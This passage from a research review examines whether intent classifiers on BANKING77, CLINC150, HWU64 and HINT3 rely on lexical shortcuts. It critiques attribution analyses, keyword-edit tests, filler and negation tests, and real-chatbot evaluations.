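A bigger problem is that closeness in meaning could cause both the shared keywords and the errors. Suppose 100 of the 2,926 pairs of BANKING77 intents are close in meaning, and 80 of these share keywords. Of the other 2,826 pairs, 141 share keywords. Suppose also that shared keywords cause no errors, and that errors depend only on meaning, with two for every close pair and one for every hundred distant pairs. The classifier then makes about 228 errors, and 71% of them fall between intents that share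 keywords, although such pairs are less than 8% of all pairs.

Comparing only the close pairs would show that shared keywords are not associated with more errors, since the 80 pairs with shared keywords and the 20 without them both average two errors. A chart of the 15 intents with the most errors can't show this, because it leaves out the close pairs that share keywords and produce few errors.

The keywords also come from Llama 3, but RoBERTa made the errors and may rely on different words. The paper calculated integrated gradients from RoBERTa for its training method, and those scores would have been a better basis for explaining RoBERTa's errors.

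Llama's scores may exaggerate the overlap. The paper describes adding the list of intents to the prompt only for its own scoring method, so the prompts in the LIME runs probably didn't include the alternatives. Many of the labels contain "card", including card_arrival, activate_my_card and card_not_working. "Card" in a request probably makes all of these labels more likely, whether or not RoBERTa confuses the intents.

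The correlation of 0.8 between LIME and SHAP does little to validate the keywords, because the two methods are so closely related. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attribution methods with direct interventions on a network's internal features, and found that closer agreement among the methods did not mean closer agreement with the causal effects. Those features were not words, but the same caution applies to the agreement between LIME and SHAP here.

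Tests with planted words are also discouraging. In *XAI-Units*, LIME scored 0.367 on a language model with a planted trigger, while deleting one feature at a time scored 1.000 (higher is better). On another version of the model, both methods scored below 0.1. Bastings and colleagues found that results also depend on the settings, and that some settings dismissed in earlier work found planted shortcuts better than the recommended ones.

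Finally, the overlap analysis doesn't test whether errors disappear when words are removed or changed. The paper does remove words for a separate measure of how well explanations match predictions. With full training data, RoBERTa lost an average of 57% of its confidence when the words its explanations ranked highest were removed. This shows that the words matter to the predictions, as they would for any competent classifier, but not that they cause the errors.

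*Hybrid Attribution Priors* reports no word counts from the training data for the intents that RoBERTa confused. Ribeiro and colleagues reported such a count for a classifier they trained to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, which got 94% of new posts right. Applied to this classifier, LIME gave a high score to "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject, so the classifier had no legitimate reason to use it. The training data confirmed the word's association with atheism, since it appeared in 22% of the posts and 99% of those were about atheism.

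Gupta and colleagues show that shared words can mislead when nobody examines the errors individually. They sorted the 737 remaining errors of their product classifier by source. The most common confusion, with 114 errors, was labelling "Car Interior & Exterior" products as "Car Interior". The names share most of their words, but the confusion arose because the category list had two labels for the same concept. They attributed 31% of all the errors to overlapping meaning and 21% to inconsistencies in the category list. They did not count lexical shortcuts separately, so some of the other errors could still be due to them.

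### Smaller observations on individual words

Gauthier-Melançon and colleagues found a possible case in CLINC150 of a classifier confusing intents because they share a word. Their DistilBERT classifier got 99.2% of the training requests right, but only about 75% of those with the intent "what is your name" and 82% of those with "change user name". They noticed that errors were especially common in requests containing "name".

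This might have little to do with confusion between the two intents. The tool treated any prediction below 50% confidence as out of scope, and the classifier's confidence for "what is your name" peaked at around 60% to 70%. Some of the errors may therefore be correct predictions that fell below the threshold. The 99.2% figure does not reflect this threshold, but the figures for the two intents may.

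The evidence for "reservations" is better. The classifier relied heavily on the plural to predict "accept reservations", and it made mistakes on validation requests that contained "reservation" instead. Asking whether a restaurant takes "a reservation" means the same as asking whether it takes "reservations", so closeness in meaning between intents is a poor explanation for these errors.

Rida (2026), in *TRACER*, provides pairs of BANKING77 requests with similar meanings but different wording. TRACER trains a small classifier on sentence embeddings to imitate the labels that the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives to customer requests. If the small classifier seems likely to agree with Sonnet, it handles the request itself, and otherwise it defers to Sonnet. With a target of 95% agreement, it handled 83.2% of the test requests. Sonnet gave both requests in each of these pairs the same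 label:

| Sonnet's label | Handled by the small classifier | Deferred to Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| activate_my_card | "What is the procedure for activating this card?" | "How do I get started when I get my card?" |
| automatic_top_up | "i need help finding the auto top up option." | "How can I Use theretotop option?" |
| atm_support | "Are there ATM fees?" | "Do any of your machines provide cash from my home country?" |
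| refund_not_showing_up | "I returned an item but don't see it on my account?" | "Why hasn't my return cleared my account?" |

In the pairs for activation, automatic top-ups and cash machines, only the handled request contains the most specific word or phrase in the label, which suggests that the classifier relies on those words. The refund pair doesn't fit this pattern, because both requests contain "return" and neither contains "refund". In a fifth pair, the deferred request mentions Apple Pay, as its label does, but it also reports a top-up that isn't working, which could suggest another intent.

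Rida attributes the deferrals to vaguer phrasing that could fit a neighbouring intent, which is plausible for most of them. The pairs are also deliberately extreme, and a deferral only means that the classifier was unsure. "Are there ATM fees?", which the classifier handled, may be more worrying. It arguably belongs to cash_withdrawal_charge, so both Sonnet and its imitator may have relied on the keyword "ATM".

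Keyword rules show how well keywords alone can identify an intent. KR Labs' *Benchmarks* reports a test of RuleChef, in which a language model writes keyword patterns that then classify requests without the model. The 108 patterns for five BANKING77 intents caught 95% of exchange_rate requests, 82% of pending_cash_withdrawal, 62% of card_arrival, 40% of disposable_card_limits and 22% of beneficiary_not_allowed. Customers who can't add a beneficiary probably describe the problem in many different ways.

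The patterns assigned no request to the wrong intent, but the five intents are not closely related. One pattern for card deliveries matches any request in which "track", "delivery", "status", "arrival", "come" or "received" appears before "card". It would match "What is the delivery time for a new card?", which asks for an estimate. The test could not expose this mistake because card_delivery_estimate was not among the five intents.

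In a similar run in *RuleChef*, the patterns identified the right intent for 61% of requests, compared with 95% for a simple classifier trained on sentence embeddings. That classifier must have used something beyond the patterns for at least a third of the requests. It may have recognised paraphrases or learned many more words than the patterns contain.

### Results that would separate the explanations

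Deleting a word is not always a fair test for a shortcut. Without "hasn't", the request "Card hasn't arrived" becomes "Card arrived", so a classifier that understands the message perfectly should also change its prediction. A better test replaces or removes the suspect word without changing the meaning, as when "please" disappears from the earlier example, "How long until it arrives, please?" Researchers could also retrain the classifier after making the word equally common in both intents, and ask several people to label the original request. The likely results differ by cause:

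| Cause of the error | Change the word but keep the meaning | Balance the word in training | Ask several people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical shortcut | Prediction often becomes correct | Fewer errors | Most choose the dataset's label |
| Close meaning without a shortcut | Prediction usually stays wrong | Little change | Most choose the dataset's label |
| Wrong label | Prediction usually stays the same | Little change, unless the wrong labels follow the word | Most choose another label |
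| Ambiguous request or overlapping definitions | Prediction may stay the same or change | Little change | People disagree |

These tests need controls, because any edit can change the prediction of a classifier that is nearly undecided. If the classifier uses "please" as a shortcut to card_arrival, removing the word should correct more errors than removing an equally common word with no link to either intent. It should also make the classifier less confident about requests containing "please" that do belong to card_arrival, since the shortcut gives the right label for them. Experiments that edit requests, mask keywords or alter training intervene on words in this way, so they are better evidence about causes than the overlap analysis.

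## Tests that edit the words of a request

One test for lexical shortcuts, keyword addition, inserts a few words typical of a second intent into a request and keeps the original label. For example, "My new card still hasn't arrived" could become "My new card still hasn't arrived, and the delivery estimate was Monday". The customer is still reporting a missing card, so card_arrival is still the right label, even though the request now contains "delivery estimate".

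Keyword replacement replaces words typical of the first intent with words typical of the second. Changing "arrived" to "been delivered" gives "My new card still hasn't been delivered", which means the same as the original. A heavier edit gives "What is the delivery estimate for my new card?", which is a different question with a different correct intent. A classifier should change its prediction after the second edit, but if it does so after the first, it has probably relied too much on a word.

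### Keyword edits on the three main datasets

*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* applies both edits to BANKING77, HWU64 and CLINC150. It first builds a list of keywords for each intent by scoring the words in every training request with its own variant of LIME and combining the scores by intent.

Each intent is then paired with other, randomly chosen target intents that supply the misleading words: one in HWU64, two in BANKING77 and three in CLINC150. GPT-4o receives the original request, both labels, and the target's keywords and example requests, and writes the edited version. The table shows how a RoBERTa classifier with ordinary training did on the original and edited requests.

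| Dataset | Training examples | Original requests | Edited requests | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | all | 92.63% | 70.29% | 22.3 |
| BANKING77 | 5 per intent | 74.04% | 53.82% | 20.2 |
| CLINC150 | 5 per intent | 87.99% | 71.70% | 16.3 |
| HWU64 | 5 per intent | 75.56% | 62.36% | 13.2 |

With all the training data, the error rate on BANKING77 rises from 7% to 30%. Accuracy falls slightly more with the full training set than with five examples per intent, so more data doesn't make the classifier more resistant to these edits. If the problem were mainly words that happened to appear in a handful of examples, the full training set should have helped.

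The sizes of the falls don't match how close the intents are either. HWU64 had the smallest fall, but if shortcuts mainly cause trouble between close intents, CLINC150 should have had it, because its intents are the furthest apart. HWU64's requests are also the shortest, so one or two extra words make up more of the request than they would in BANKING77.

The random choice of targets may explain this. An intent with three close neighbours in BANKING77 has 76 possible targets, so only about 4% of its edits would use words from one of the three. A more typical edit would add words about exchange rates to a request about a missing card. The test would mostly measure confusion between distant intents, even in datasets with many close ones. The paper measures the keyword overlap of each pair of intents as a sign of difficulty, but it doesn't state whether the overlap affects the choice of target.

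The different numbers of targets further complicate the comparison. If targets are chosen at random, using more of them shouldn't change the expected fall, but it makes the result more reliable. CLINC150 has 450 combinations of intent and target and HWU64 has only 64, so chance affects the HWU64 result more. If the paper favours difficult targets, using a single target per intent should make HWU64 the hardest test of the three, which makes its small fall even more surprising.

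### Whether the edited requests keep their labels

A bigger concern is that some of the edits may change what the customer wants. The paper specifies that the true label stays the same for keyword addition, but for keyword replacement, the GPT-4o prompt includes the instruction "Ensure the modified text is classified into the new target class". A request that meets this requirement may well belong to the new intent. The paper describes replacement as misleading the classifier towards the other label, which implies that the original label still counts as correct. If so, a classifier that correctly recognizes the new intent would be marked wrong.

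The choice of keywords makes a change of intent more likely, because the scoring method is meant to favour distinguishing words, and replacing one of these usually isn't safe. *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification* gives the examples "Set up an alarm for 9 AM tomorrow" and "delete all the alarms", in which the verbs identify the action. Replacing "set up" with "delete" in the first request turns it into a request to delete an alarm. Replacing a typical word such as "arrived" is less likely to change the intent.

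The prompts are also inconsistent. The addition prompt first instructs GPT-4o to add keywords from the other intent without changing the classification. It then specifies keywords from the "source class" and text that stays in the "target class", but elsewhere the paper uses "source" for the original intent and "target" for the other one. The first line of the replacement prompt instructs GPT-4o to replace the original intent's keywords with the other intent's, but the first numbered requirement reverses the swap. GPT-4o may still have made the intended edits, but checking this requires reading the edited requests.

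The paper reports no human check of these requests and no separate scores for addition and replacement. Changed labels could in principle account for the whole fall in accuracy. Suppose 24% of the edited BANKING77 requests belong to a new intent, the classifier never chooses the old label for them, and the edits do no other harm. A classifier with 92.63% accuracy would then score about 70%, as RoBERTa did. If half the edited requests are replacements, slightly under half of those would need to have changed intent, which is quite possible given the instructions.

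Another result in the paper makes this extreme case less likely. RoBERTa gets 84.97% on the same edited requests when its training also uses attribution scores. If that version never chose the old label for a changed request either, at most 15% of the requests can have changed intent. Those changes would lower the ordinary classifier's score to 78.7%, leaving about 8 of the 22 points for the edits to explain. The true share of changed requests could be higher than 15%, because a changed request may keep enough of its old wording for a classifier to choose the old label anyway.

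Even those 8 points may not all come from misleading keywords, because inserting any words can make a request awkward or unlike the training data. The paper has no control that inserts words unrelated to any intent.

The keyword lists also limit which shortcuts the test can find. Because they come from Llama 3, which had no training on these datasets, they should mostly contain words whose meaning fits the label. "Please" would probably not be on the list for card_arrival, even if RoBERTa had learned to associate the two. The test can show that a classifier gives relevant words too much weight, but it will mostly miss words linked to a label only because of how the data was collected. Some of the classifiers in the paper also learn from the same scores, so keywords from an independent source would make the comparison between training methods fairer.

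Some newer tests are designed more carefully to preserve the meaning of a request. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) uses GPT-4o to disguise maths problems as coding tasks that are meant to remain recognisable to people as maths.

### Fillers, synonyms and misheard words

Other tests change words without pointing to a particular wrong intent. Alfonso-Hermelo, Rashid and colleagues (2021), in *NATURE*, imitated the way people speak to voice assistants. They made one small change to each test request, using ten types of edit:

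- Four types add a filler at the start, at the end, or before or after the verb, as in "okay so add tune to sxsw fresh playlist".
- Five types replace a word with a supposed synonym, chosen by BERT.
- One type replaces a word with another that sounds similar, such as "watch" with "which".

They tested two neural networks on the flight enquiries in ATIS, the SNIPS voice requests and NLU-ED, a version of Liu and colleagues' home-robot data with 69 intents. The table shows the intent accuracy of the better network, which uses BERT.

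| Edit | ATIS (18 intents) | SNIPS (7 intents) | NLU-ED (69 intents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 98.3% | 85.1% |
| Filler after the verb | 96.5% | 98.0% | 84.1% |
| Filler before the verb | 96.5% | 98.3% | 83.6% |
| Filler at the start | 96.2% | 97.1% | 80.8% |
| Filler at the end | 96.3% | 97.7% | 78.0% |
| Stop word replaced | 94.8% | 96.7% | 78.9% |
| Similar-sounding word | 92.7% | 94.6% | 74.2% |
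| Verb replaced | 95.3% | 95.1% | 74.2% |
| Adjective replaced | 92.7% | 95.4% | 69.7% |
| Adverb replaced | 89.1% | 94.3% | 65.6% |

The falls of up to 40% in the paper's abstract are for a stricter measure, which requires the network to identify both the intent and every detail, such as a playlist name or a date. A filler at the end mostly causes errors in the details, since it lowers the average on this measure from 80.6% to 40.3% but average intent accuracy only from 93.3% to 90.7%.

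The exception is NLU-ED, where a filler at the end of a request lowers intent accuracy by 7 points. Fillers such as "please and thank you" and "if you can" never change the intent, though "right now", also on the list, occasionally could. Filler edits give better evidence of sensitivity to irrelevant words than keyword edits do, because there is little doubt about the correct label. When Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues applied LIME to misclassified SNIPS requests, it often gave the added filler a high weight.

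This result still doesn't show that the fillers are lexical shortcuts. The network may have associated "please" with one intent, or it may perform poorly on endings that were rare in its training data. The paper doesn't report how often the fillers occur in each intent's training requests or which intents the network wrongly predicted.

NLU-ED also has many more intents than ATIS, so a small edit has more chances to shift the prediction to a closely related intent. That would fit the idea that irrelevant words matter most when the choice is already close. ATIS is a poor comparison, though. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) notes that 70.8% of ATIS test requests have the same intent, "flight", so a classifier that falls back on the most common label will usually be right.

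The synonym results are less trustworthy than the filler results. BERT's suggested replacements fit the sentence but often differ in meaning from the original word. For "large", they include "unusual" and "dangerous" as well as "big". In one of the paper's examples, "add tune to sxsw fresh playlist" becomes "play tune to sxsw fresh playlist", which is arguably now a request to play music. Keyword replacement has the same flaw.

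Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues conclude from the low scores for adjectives and adverbs that the networks rely on these words as clues. A simpler explanation is that their program replaces a noun when a request has no adjective or adverb to replace. Short commands rarely contain adverbs, so the adverb edit must often remove a noun, which tends to be much more important. Their example of an adverb edit replaces the noun "tune", turning "add tune to sxsw fresh playlist" into "add prior to sxsw fresh playlist".

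Unlike *Hybrid Attribution Priors*, this study had people check the labels. Fourteen researchers, in two groups, judged 120 edited requests, spread evenly over the datasets and types of edit, and 12 unedited ones chosen for their quality. One group considered the intent label reasonable for 89.0% of the edited requests and the other for 85.9%, compared with about 97.5% for the unedited ones. Editing therefore seems to have made the label unreasonable for roughly a tenth of the requests.

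When the type of edit was random, the BERT network's average accuracy fell by only 4.2 points, from 93.3% to 89.1%. This is less than the damage that people saw, so the network must often have kept the original label for requests that no longer clearly deserved it. On NLU-ED the fall was 9.0 points. That is not far below the 13.2 points for keyword edits on HWU64, which contains much the same requests, although those edits were meant to mislead. (The RoBERTa classifier in that test had only five examples per intent, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable.)

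A harder version of the test uses the edit of each request that leaves another BERT classifier least confident in the correct label. Accuracy on NLU-ED then falls to 62.7%. This selection probably favours edits that changed the meaning, since a good classifier should lose confidence in the old label when it no longer fits. Doubling the training data with automatically altered requests raised the score only to 64.0% and lowered accuracy on the unedited requests from 85.1% to 83.8%.

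Using the testing tool Checklist, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues removed final punctuation from requests that had it and added it to those that didn't. The BERT network's intent accuracy fell from 85.1% to 26.3% on NLU-ED but changed by less than a point on ATIS and SNIPS. If only a few kinds of training request ended in a full stop or question mark, the network may have learned to treat the mark as a strong sign of certain intents. The edit could also have disrupted the network in some other way, and the paper doesn't report which intents it predicted. Swapping first names, places and numbers for others of the same kind had no effect on NLU-ED accuracy, so the network wasn't relying on particular names.

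Ganesh and colleagues ran similar tests in 2026 on language models that had only a list of intents and no labelled examples. They used 500 requests from MASSIVE, a voice-assistant dataset with 60 intents, and concentrated on the 28 models that got more than 30% of the unedited requests right. Removing punctuation made almost no difference. Swapping two neighbouring words lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on average and 6.4 at most. Typing errors lowered it much more, by 1.3 points for one model and up to 25.9 for another. The model with the best score on unedited requests lost 11.7 points.

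These models could not have learned from labelled examples that a punctuation mark goes with an intent, so the small effect of punctuation on them is consistent with the shortcut explanation for the 2021 result. The support is weak because the datasets differ and Ganesh and colleagues only removed punctuation, whereas Checklist also added it. Changing everything to lower case did not change any model's score, which suggests that the requests were already in lower case. If they also had little punctuation, removing it barely changed them. The results for typing errors come from a single random set of errors, so the measured differences between models are rough estimates.

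### Negations and implied requests

Fillers test whether a classifier ignores words that don't matter. The opposite test adds a small word that matters a great deal, such as "not". Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?*, compared three kinds of request:

- An original request: "I want to order a pizza"
- A negation: "I don't want to order pizza"
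- An implicature, which implies the intent without stating it: "I am really hungry"

They tested sentence encoders rather than complete classifiers. For an original request u, an implicature p and a negation n, the encoder f succeeds if

D(f(u), f(p)) < D(f(u), f(n))

where D is one minus the cosine similarity. In other words, the original should be closer to the request that implies the same intent than to the one that rejects it.

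GPT-4 generated the test requests from BANKING77, HWU64 and CLINC150. Asking it to negate a request didn't always work. For example, it turned "are there restrictions for carry-ons on Delta" into "are there no restrictions for carry-ons on delta", which has the same intent. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote negated versions of each intent by hand and had GPT-4 edit the requests to match. For the implicatures, GPT-3.5 generated ten situations for each intent, such as a honeymooner who wants travel alerts, and GPT-4 generated three requests for each situation.

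People checked a sample of the requests and judged that all 59 originals conveyed the intent, as did 52 of 59 implicatures and 9 of 59 negations. Negations are not supposed to convey the intent, so about 12% of the implicatures and 15% of the negations were faulty, which is too few to explain the encoders' results. The table shows the range of success rates for four encoders. Random guessing would succeed half the time.

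| Starting request | Should be closer | Should be further away | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Implicature | Negation | 2.0% to 3.9% |
| Original | Another request with the same intent | Negation | 19.1% to 24.0% |
| Implicature | Original | Negation | 67.3% to 71.0% |
| Another request with the same intent | Original | Negation | 84.3% to 87.5% |

The success rate in the first row is far below chance. Zhang and colleagues interpret it as a lack of understanding of negation and implicature, but it needs another explanation, because an encoder that knew nothing about negation would get about half of the comparisons right if nothing else favoured either side.

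Shared vocabulary is the obvious possible explanation. "I want to order a pizza" and "I don't want to order pizza" have five of seven distinct words in common, an overlap of 0.71, while "I want to order a pizza" and "I am really hungry" share only "I", an overlap of 0.11. When the starting request is "I am really hungry", it shares only "I" with each of the others, so word overlap gives neither an advantage, and the encoders do better than chance. The third row is therefore the fairer test of negation, and its result of about 70% is mediocre but not disastrous.

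Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined this problem using short software and clinical instructions. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but replace most of the words when they restate it. In one encoder, "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the same sentence beginning with "Administer", although acting on the wrong one could hurt someone.

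Frias tested nine encoder configurations on two tasks and measured the probability that a faithful restatement scores as more similar to the original than a reversal does. When the reversals shared many words with the original and the restatements shared few, this probability was exactly zero in 13 of the 18 cases and at most 0.04 in the rest. When restatements and reversals shared equally many words with the original, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. The two best configurations reached 0.79 to 0.90 in a direct comparison of complete reversals with paraphrases, where both had high word overlap with the original.

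This strongly suggests that the 2% to 4% in Zhang and colleagues' test mostly reflects word overlap. Frias used only 80 pairs, labeled by one annotator, and none were customer requests, so the exact numbers may not carry over to intents. The basic problem should still carry over, because a negated request in BANKING77 also keeps most of its words.

Zhang and colleagues also had the encoders choose between the name of an intent and the name of its negated version, which presumably share most of their words. The best encoder, instructor-large, chose correctly for 87.4% of the negated requests and 89.6% of the original requests. Its embeddings clearly contain information about negation, but the words a request shares with its negated version have more effect on the distance between their embeddings. A nearest-neighbour classifier relies on these distances, while a trained classification layer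 can learn to give "not" more weight.

Implicatures caused more trouble in a normal classification test. With ten examples per intent, instructor-large got 86.2% of the original requests right but only 34.3% of the implicatures. The encoder may need familiar words to recognise an intent, but many implicatures also fit several intents. "Set the mood please" could be a request to change the lights or play music, and "i can't decide what to have for dinner" is labelled flip_coin but could just as well be about recipes or restaurants.

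To estimate what was achievable, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the five intents that instructor-large considered most likely, plus the correct one. GPT-4 chose the correct one 55.2% of the time. They take the gap between 34.3% and 55.2% as room for improvement. The comparison favors GPT-4, because it chose from at most six intents, always including the correct one. It still failed on 45% of the requests, which suggests that a large share of them are ambiguous, although current language models might do better.

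Newer encoders seem to handle negation somewhat better. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) tested whether encoders pick a sentence's paraphrase over its negation. Recent general-purpose encoders mostly beat two older ones, and larger encoders tended to beat smaller ones. The improvement is encouraging because word overlap also favours the wrong answer in this test, but the scores still combine two different abilities. The paper also uses a benchmark called SemAntoNeg, in which all three answers contain negations and antonyms, so an encoder can't succeed just by avoiding the sentence with "not".

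*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) uses the NevIR benchmark, whose design mostly removes the advantage of lexical overlap. Each item has two contrasting queries and two documents, one answering each query. An encoder passes an item only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries, which happens 25% of the time by chance. An encoder that always prefers the same document fails every item. The same design could test closely related intents by pairing "Card hasn't arrived" and "When will my card arrive?" with definitions of their intents, and giving credit only when a classifier matches both correctly.

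Better handling of negation may not raise ordinary accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained instructor-large further on generated requests with the same or a different intent. Its success rate at comparing a same-intent request with a negation rose from 23.4% to 51.1%, but its accuracy on the original test requests rose only from 86.2% to 87.2%. A variant trained without the generated same-intent requests did even better on the negation comparison, at 56.7% on the development data, but its classification accuracy fell from 86.1% to 83.0%. Training a model to separate requests that share most of their words can evidently also separate requests with the same intent.

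## Tests with unfamiliar wording and real customer queries

Edited requests can sound artificial, and an edit sometimes changes which intent is right. Researchers can instead test a classifier on requests that people wrote themselves but whose wording or source differs from the training data, usually called an out-of-distribution test set. Some researchers pick the least familiar requests from an existing test set, some take requests for the same intents from another dataset, and some use messages that customers sent to a live chatbot. Accuracy falls in nearly all of these tests, but lexical shortcuts are only one of several possible reasons.

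### The least familiar requests in each intent

Qi and colleagues made harder versions of the three main test sets. For each intent, they kept the five test requests whose wording was least similar to that of the intent's training requests, according to their TF-IDF measure. The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa and of the default classifier in Rasa, an open-source chatbot toolkit. The Rasa classifier uses word counts. Both models were trained on all the training data.

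| Dataset | Requests kept | RoBERTa, full test set | RoBERTa, difficult subset | Rasa, full test set | Rasa, difficult subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 385 of 3,080 | 94.1% | 83.8% | 89.9% | 76.9% |
| CLINC150 | 750 of 4,500 | 97.0% | 88.4% | 89.4% | 68.3% |
| HWU64 | 320 of 1,076 | 92.1% | 88.5% | 84.9% | 78.9% |

Five requests per intent make up 30% of HWU64's small test set, compared with 12.5% of BANKING77's, so many of those selected from HWU64 are probably not very unusual. The small falls on HWU64 therefore don't mean that classifiers cope better with unfamiliar wording there.

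Rasa's score fell more than RoBERTa's on every dataset, partly because the test excludes requests that share words with the training data, and Rasa relies on those shared words. On CLINC150, Rasa fell 21 points and RoBERTa 9, but on BANKING77 they fell 13 and 10. USE, a pretrained sentence encoder, matched Rasa on the full BANKING77 test set but did slightly worse on the difficult requests, at 74.5%. Pretraining can teach a classifier that "turn up" means "arrive". This helps when only one intent is about arrivals, but it isn't enough to tell whether a customer is reporting a missing card or asking when it will arrive.

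The scores also suggest that RoBERTa made about 135 errors on CLINC150, of which about 87, nearly two thirds, were in the difficult subset. On BANKING77, only about 62 of its 182 errors were in the difficult subset, so most were on requests with fairly familiar wording. Closely related intents could easily produce this pattern, because a request can share many words with its own intent and just as many with a neighbouring one.

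Some of the difficult requests may have the wrong label. If someone mislabelled a question about contactless payments as card_arrival, it would share few important words with the training requests for card_arrival, so the selection would probably pick it. If 2% of the BANKING77 test labels are wrong, 62 requests are mislabelled, the same as the number of errors RoBERTa made in the subset. They are unlikely to all be in the subset, since a mislabelled request can still share many words with its wrong intent. But Qi and colleagues report no check of the labels, so the 10-point fall is an upper estimate of the effect of unfamiliar wording.

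More training data helps a lot. RoBERTa's accuracy on the difficult BANKING77 requests rose from 57.1% with five examples per intent to 83.8% with the full training set, a gain of 27 points. On the keyword-edited requests described earlier, the same increase in data raised accuracy by only 16 points, from a similar starting point. This makes sense if much of the trouble with unfamiliar wording is missing vocabulary. Each new example can introduce another way of asking for something, but it won't necessarily teach the classifier to give less weight to a misleading word.

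### Real messages to three chatbots

The difficult subsets still come from the same source as the training data. *HINT3* (Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2020), from the chatbot company Haptik, uses separate sources for its training and test queries. Specialists studied customers' past messages and tried to imitate them in the training queries. The test queries are the first messages that real users sent to three live chatbots over 15 days, and they include slang, misspellings and broken grammar. The table counts only test queries that fit one of the supported intents.

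| Chatbot | Intents | Training queries | Training queries without near-duplicates | Test queries | Annotator agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress (mattresses) | 21 | 328 | 180 | 231 | 75.8% |
| Curekart (fitness supplements) | 28 | 600 | 413 | 452 | 80.0% |
| Powerplay11 (online games) | 59 | 471 | 261 | 275 | 73.4% |

Arora and colleagues tested four chatbot platforms and a fine-tuned BERT, first with the full training data and then without near-duplicates. They used a neural network that estimates whether one sentence implies another, and discarded a query if it and an earlier query for the same intent seemed to imply each other. The next table shows each system's accuracy with the full training data and, in brackets, how many points it lost without near-duplicates.

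| System | SOFMattress | Curekart | Powerplay11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogflow (Google) | 73.1% (−7.8) | 75.0% (−3.8) | 59.6% (−4.0) |
| Rasa | 69.2% (−13.0) | 84.0% (−3.5) | 49.0% (−10.5) |
| LUIS (Microsoft) | 59.3% (−10.0) | 72.5% (−0.9) | 48.0% (−4.0) |
| Haptik | 72.2% (−8.2) | 80.3% (−0.5) | 66.5% (−7.3) |
| BERT | 73.5% (−16.4) | 83.6% (−1.3) | 58.5% (−5.5) |

These scores are far below the 90% or more that similar systems reached on datasets written by crowd workers. Removing near-duplicate training queries lowered accuracy by between 0.6% (Haptik on Curekart) and 22.3% (BERT on SOFMattress), relative to each system's original accuracy. Arora and colleagues argue that a system that understood the training queries should lose almost no accuracy, since the remaining queries have the same meanings. They conclude that all the systems had learned spurious patterns.

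### "Ergo 7272 inches price?"

Their best example is a message to the mattress chatbot, "Ergo 7272 inches price?" The customer wants to know the price of an Ergo mattress, probably one measuring 72 by 72 inches. The right intent is MATTRESS_COST, but all four platforms chose ERGO_FEATURES. The training queries for MATTRESS_COST include "Price of mattress" and "Custom size cost", while those for ERGO_FEATURES include "Features of Ergo mattress" and "Tell me about SOF Ergo mattress".

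In a query about the price of an Ergo, "price" is the word that distinguishes MATTRESS_COST from ERGO_FEATURES. Customers may use the name "Ergo" when asking about either features or price, but a classifier can still give the name more weight. Suppose each intent has 16 training queries. "Ergo" occurs in 12 of the ERGO_FEATURES queries and one of the MATTRESS_COST queries, while "price" occurs in one and eight, respectively. In a classifier that adds up evidence from word counts, "Ergo" contributes log₂ 12, or 3.6 bits, in favour of ERGO_FEATURES, and "price" contributes log₂ 8, or 3 bits, in favour of MATTRESS_COST. If the other words are neutral, the classifier gives ERGO_FEATURES a probability of 60% and chooses it. The name outweighs the more relevant word in this example because most customers who ask about the Ergo's features use its name, while those who ask about money also write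 "cost" or "how much".

This would be a lexical shortcut, which is a plausible explanation for an error that four different platforms made. It would also be easy to test. The name "Ergo" probably caused the error if the platforms chose MATTRESS_COST for "7272 inches price?", or for the original message after retraining with a few more price queries that mention the Ergo. *HINT3* reports neither experiment. The message is also very short and contains a number that the systems had probably never seen, so there may have been few other cues to its intent.

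Another error looks like a shortcut but may come from a misspelling. A customer who wanted to try a mattress at home wrote "Trail option are there". Three platforms chose the intent for cash on delivery, and Rasa chose the one for monthly instalments. The training queries for those intents include "Can I get COD option?" and "You guys provide EMI option?", so the systems may have relied on the word "option", which doesn't indicate what the customer wants. But they may have done so only because the customer misspelled "trial", in which case better handling of spelling would fix the error.

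A third example is more debatable. The correct label for "20 % discount available on emi" is OFFERS, but all four platforms chose EMI, the intent for monthly instalments. The customer is asking about a discount on instalments, so either label is defensible.

### Other reasons for the low scores

The annotators of *HINT3* also disagreed often, giving the same label to only 73% to 80% of the test queries, mainly because some intents had unclear or overlapping definitions. Specialists settled the conflicts. In February 2021 the team released a second version of the data because a few labels were wrong.

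The best systems appear to be less accurate than individual annotators, even though their accuracy is close to the rate at which annotators agree with each other. If two annotators err independently and never make the same mistake, the 75.8% agreement on SOFMattress means that each matches the final label about 87% of the time (0.87 × 0.87 ≈ 0.758). The same calculation gives 89% for Curekart and 86% for Powerplay11. The best system was about 14 points below this level on SOFMattress, 5 on Curekart and 19 on Powerplay11. These gaps are rough, because the agreement rates also cover messages that fit no intent.

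The gap is larger for datasets with less training data. Powerplay11 has eight training queries per intent, SOFMattress has 16 and Curekart has 21. BANKING77 has about 130, and when Qi and colleagues cut this to five, BERT's accuracy on the ordinary test set fell from 93.3% to 68.3%. BERT scored 58.5% on Powerplay11, which has fewer intents than BANKING77 and slightly more examples per intent than the reduced version. A shortage of examples could therefore explain most of BERT's errors on Powerplay11, with real customers' wording, unclear definitions and everything else accounting for perhaps ten percentage points.

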